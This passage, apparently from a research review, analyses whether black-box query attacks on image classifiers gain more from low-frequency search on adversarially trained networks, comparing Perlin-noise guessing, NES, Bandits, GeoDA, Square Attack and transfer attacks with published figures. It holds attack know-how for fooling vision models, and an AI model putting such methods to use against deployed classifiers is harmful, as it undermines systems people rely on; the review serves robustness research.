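the square root of the predicted query advantage. The observed ratio is $11.15/4.28 \approx 2.6$, and its square is 6.8. If Perlin noise behaves like sampling from a subspace, an attack that estimates gradients should need about a seventh as many probes with smooth noise as with pixel noise.

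That estimate is shaky because the perturbations are large. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as in the team's other experiments, a length of 11.15 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 26/255 per pixel value, and the gradient may change a lot over that distance. The bigger limitation is that the team didn't repeat the guessing on a standard Tiny ImageNet network. Maiya and colleagues found that such networks already react mostly to low and middle frequencies, so the ratio might have been just as large on a standard network.

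For the targeted track, the team used the boundary attack. Perlin noise reduced the median perturbation length from 20.2 to 15.1. Adding gradients from two substitute networks, one of them adversarially trained, reduced it to 9.5, and the attack took second place. The gradients produced a larger reduction (37%) than the Perlin noise (25%), so the attack's rank in the contest isn't a measure of how well low frequencies work.

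For the team's targeted attacks on a standard Inception network, interpolating between the reported success rates gives a query advantage of about 2 at a success rate of 17% and about 2.7 at 33%. These figures can't be compared directly with the contest results, because the contest used smaller images, different architectures and a different measure of success.

The team learned from personal correspondence that most of the winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training and that none seemed to use a denoiser. The benefit of smooth noise in the contest therefore probably didn't come from getting past a denoiser. But the frequency measurements that show a clear shift are for networks trained with multi-step adversarial training, and the contest may be weak evidence about those networks.

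### A reversal between NES and Bandits

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, tested a defense that shifts each input toward the label the classifier already predicts. Their baseline results, without this defense, include two score-based attacks, NES and Bandits, on standard and adversarially trained networks. NES samples noise in the full space. Bandits relies on the assumptions that neighboring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. *Guessing Smart* calls the first assumption "essentially a low-frequency bias".

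The table gives percent accuracy on clean images and under each attack. TRADES, HYDRA and AWP are variants of multi-step adversarial training. The results for standard networks are after 10,000 queries.

| Network | Clean | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| Standard, ImageNet | 79.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| HYDRA, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 69.8 |
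| AWP, CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| AWP, CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 39.8 |

Bandits was a stronger attack than NES on every adversarially trained network, but weaker on both standard ones. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy by about twice as many points as NES. The theory predicts a difference in this direction for CIFAR-10, where a standard network's gradient is spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

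This is only a hint, because the two attacks differ in more than smoothness. Bandits also reuses information from earlier steps, which should work better if adversarial training makes the gradient change more slowly across the input. The standard CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, while the robust networks had whatever architecture their developers chose. Alfarra and colleagues don't state the perturbation budgets for NES and Bandits. Their Bandits result on ImageNet looks weak compared with the one in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), where Bandits failed on only 1.4% of images on a standard ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries at a budget of 0.05. Settings that happened to suit NES could explain part of the reversal.

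Alfarra and colleagues also ran two label-only attacks on the AWP network, using 100 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 88% to 86% under the boundary attack and to 85% under QEBA. That difference of one image is too small to show which attack is stronger. It is also unclear which version of QEBA they used and how small a subspace it searched.

### Flatter decision boundaries

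Adversarial training changes the shape of the decision boundary as well as the gradient's spectrum. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) compared three label-only attacks (the boundary attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA) on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They used 300 ImageNet images that both networks classified correctly. This is the right pair of networks for the test, but the three attacks are different algorithms.

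GeoDA starts from a point on the decision boundary, adds random noise many times, and records which samples change the label. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary by averaging the noise, with the sign reversed for samples that keep the correct label. The attack then returns to the original photograph and moves in that direction until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, the perpendicular direction is the same everywhere, so this path is the shortest one to a wrong label.

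For a given number of queries, GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack found perturbations of almost the same length on the standard network, but GeoDA's were much shorter on the adversarially trained one. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to flatter boundaries, citing earlier work that found less curvature after adversarial training. Their white-box results are consistent with this explanation. DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear at each step, needed a median of two steps on the adversarially trained network and four on the standard one.

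GeoDA also has a low-frequency version, which may be a confound. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack with two ways of sampling noise, one from the full space and one from the lowest DCT coefficients. The table shows the median Euclidean length of their perturbations on a standard ResNet-50.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA, full space | GeoDA, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
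| 1,000 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 8.16 |
| 5,000 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.51 |
| 20,000 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The 2021 paper doesn't state whether it used the full-space or the low-frequency version of GeoDA. Its finding that GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack were nearly equal on the standard network fits the full-space version better, at least up to 5,000 queries, because the full-space perturbations were 16% to 19% shorter than HopSkipJumpAttack's and the low-frequency ones were 37% to 44% shorter. If the 2021 experiments used the full space, a frequency restriction can't explain GeoDA's lead on the adversarially trained network. If they used low frequencies, flatness and frequency could both have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

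The 2020 results allow a clean comparison on the standard network because the two versions of GeoDA differ only in their noise. By interpolation between the perturbation lengths in the table, the full-space version would need about 1.6 times as many queries to find a perturbation as short as the one the low-frequency version found in 1,000. The ratio falls to 1.4 at 5,000 queries and almost to 1 at 20,000. Under a per-pixel measure, however, the low-frequency perturbations were less than half as large as the full-space ones after 1,000 queries and about a third as large after 20,000, so whether the advantage fades depends on the measure. Running both versions on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the 2021 paper would extend the comparison to an adversarially trained model.

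### Why query attacks see less of the robustness

Rahmati and colleagues (2021) also measured what they call the robustness gain, the length of the perturbation that fools the adversarially trained network divided by the length of the one that fools the standard network. For DeepFool, the lengths were 3.618 and 0.209, a gain of about 17. The query attacks generally gave lower gains, which rose with the number of queries.

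The linear model gives a way to interpret this. An attacker who moves along an estimated gradient needs a perturbation longer than the shortest possible one by a factor of 1 over the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. The gain for a query attack should therefore be

$$17 \times \frac{\text{cosine on the standard network}}{\text{cosine on the adversarially trained network}}.$$

The expected cosine for random probes in the full space doesn't depend on the gradient's spectrum, so the gain should stay at 17. The gain would be smaller for a low-frequency attack if training raised $\rho$. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.75 would multiply the cosine by $\sqrt{3}$ and lower the gain to 10. Flatter boundaries would lower the gain for either kind of attack, because more of the labels would reveal the correct side of the boundary.

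But a low gain can result from stopping the attack early rather than from weaker protection by adversarial training. These attacks start with a large perturbation and shorten it, so an attacker who stops almost immediately has a long perturbation on both networks and a gain close to 1, however much protection the training gives. In the same 2020 comparison, full-space GeoDA's perturbations on a standard network were still about 40 times as long as DeepFool's after 20,000 queries. Some of the rise in the gain with more queries probably comes from the search finding shorter perturbations.

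If adversarial training does flatten boundaries, this could counteract the rise in smooth probes' query advantage expected from the shift in the spectrum. Curvature makes labels less reliable for random probes in the full space than for smooth ones, so a flatter boundary helps the unrestricted attack more. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. Score-based attacks would be a better test of the spectrum alone because they don't depend on which side of a boundary each probe lands on.

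### Square Attack and its patches

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is one of the most effective score-based attacks, and it doesn't use the DCT. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's pixel values by the full per-pixel budget in every color channel. It then picks a random square, sets the perturbation across the whole square to either plus or minus the budget at random in each channel, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds.

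The stripes are high-frequency in one direction, but the patches are mostly smooth. The share of a patch's energy in the lowest 28 by 28 coefficients follows from its size. With the attack's usual settings on a 224-pixel image, the first patches are 50 pixels wide and have about 94% of their energy there. At 13 pixels the share is about 80%, and at 3 pixels it is about 13%. A change to a single pixel has 1.6%. (The first patch to cover an area also erases the stripes underneath, so only about half the energy of that particular change is low-frequency.)

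An ablation on a standard ResNet-50 tested the effect of this smoothness. Each version of the attack started from stripes and changed the same number of pixels per step, and all of them succeeded on every image at a budget of 0.05.

| Pixels changed in each step | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent for each pixel | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per color channel | 339 | 53 |
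| In a square | Independent for each pixel | 153 | 15 |
| In a square | One per color channel | 73 | 11 |

Within a square, replacing independent signs with a single sign per channel changes the patch from noise to a smooth block. This change alone cut the average number of queries from 153 to 73, a factor of 2.1, and the median by a factor of 1.4. Grouping the pixels into a square had a larger effect, even with independent signs inside it. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the small filters that convolutional networks apply across an image, since a square fully covers the most filter positions for a given number of pixels. A patch attack's success therefore cannot be attributed to low frequencies alone.

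Square Attack also outperformed the low-frequency version of SimBA on the standard ResNet-50 under a Euclidean budget. On images where Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA averaged 563. Square Attack can concentrate its changes in one place and revise them later, while SimBA adds cosine patterns that span the whole image and that later patterns can't undo.

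Square Attack's results on robust MNIST networks provide little evidence about frequency. With 20,000 queries and 50 restarts, the attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.25% at a per-pixel budget of 0.3, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%. Under a Euclidean budget of 2.0, the same network kept 16.7% accuracy against Square Attack and 59.8% against PGD with 100 restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this gap to misleading gradients, which don't affect Square Attack because it doesn't use gradients. MNIST images are also only 28 pixels wide, so a 28 by 28 block of coefficients covers every frequency in the image.

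### Success rates on robust ImageNet networks

Djilani and colleagues provide the best evidence of how well adversarially trained ImageNet networks resist query attacks in general. They ran nine transfer attacks and four query attacks on a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Of the query attacks, Square Attack and SignFlip use only the target's responses, while TREMBA and BASES also use substitute networks.

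TREMBA trains a generator on substitute networks and then searches its space of inputs, making about 4,000 queries. Its success rate was 89.6% on the standard network and 3.6% on the adversarially trained one. BASES adjusts the weights on a group of substitute networks in response to the target's answers, and its success rate fell from 81.1% to 2.8%. SignFlip, which sees only labels, reached 4.3% on the adversarially trained network. Square Attack reached 16.1% within 1,000 queries, a little over a third of AutoAttack's success rate. (How far Square Attack fell is unclear, because the paper gives its 79% success rate once as the figure for the standard network and once as the result of a larger budget and more queries.)

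The strongest query attack on the adversarially trained network searches mostly with smooth patches. The patches started at about 200 pixels wide and shrank to about 13, so at least four fifths of each patch's energy stayed in the lowest 28 by 28 coefficients. The attack's success fits the idea that low frequencies are the right place to search, but the comparison included no score-based attack that samples the full space. SignFlip isn't a suitable control because it doesn't use scores and its settings also halve the resolution of its search in each direction.

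Larger perturbations helped the attacker more than extra queries did. At 16/255, TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% of images, and doubling its queries raised this only to 37.8%. BASES went from 13.8% to 14.1%. The number of queries doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for these two attacks. An attack that relies on a generator or a set of substitute networks can search only a limited family of perturbations, and if none of them fools the target, further queries don't help. A low-frequency subspace could impose a similar limit, though a much looser one.

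The choice of substitute networks made a large difference. Against Swin-L, a robust transformer, BASES succeeded on 1.3% of images with standard substitutes and 12.6% after Djilani and colleagues added robust ones. Square Attack succeeded on 8.7%. BASES needs only about 20 rounds of feedback from the target, so an attacker with a good robust substitute can do better than Square Attack's smooth patches with far fewer queries. The gradients of robust networks are mostly low-frequency, which may partly explain why they transfer, but they also contain information about the particular image that a fixed frequency restriction can't supply.

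### How large a rise to expect

The query advantage can't rise much on ImageNet, even if the theory is right. Guo and colleagues' white-box results on a standard network suggest that $\rho$ is already about 0.4 for the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients. Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, adversarial training could multiply the query advantage by at most 2.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's gradient is spread nearly evenly across frequencies, and the lowest 16 by 16 coefficients hold about a quarter of the energy, so the advantage could rise from 1 to at most 4. The relative increase should therefore be clearest on small images, where Bandits overtook NES.

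Other differences between attacks can easily mask a factor of 2.5. Measured query advantages on standard ImageNet networks are mostly between 1.4 and 2.7, and Zhou and colleagues' results showed that implementation details alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. The comparisons of GeoDA with HopSkipJumpAttack and of Bandits with NES change the algorithm along with the frequencies, so they can't reliably detect an effect of this size.

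Smooth noise made random guessing and the boundary attack more effective against the defended models in the 2018 contest, so the kind of adversarial training those models used doesn't remove the benefit of low frequencies. For networks trained with multi-step adversarial training, the Bandits results and Square Attack's lead are consistent with a continuing benefit, but neither isolates the effect of low frequencies. No result so far establishes that low frequencies save more queries on an adversarially trained network than on a standard one.

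Researchers could run the missing comparison with existing attacks. The two square-patch versions from the ablation, one with independent signs and one with a single sign per channel, are well suited to it because they change the same pixels and use the same scores. Published benchmark data may also include a similar pair of attacks. According to Djilani and colleagues, *BlackboxBench* covers 29 query attacks and includes both standard and adversarially trained networks. QEBA's low-frequency version is essentially HopSkipJumpAttack with smooth probes, so success rates for both attacks on matching networks, with the same budget and query cap, would approximate the four runs.
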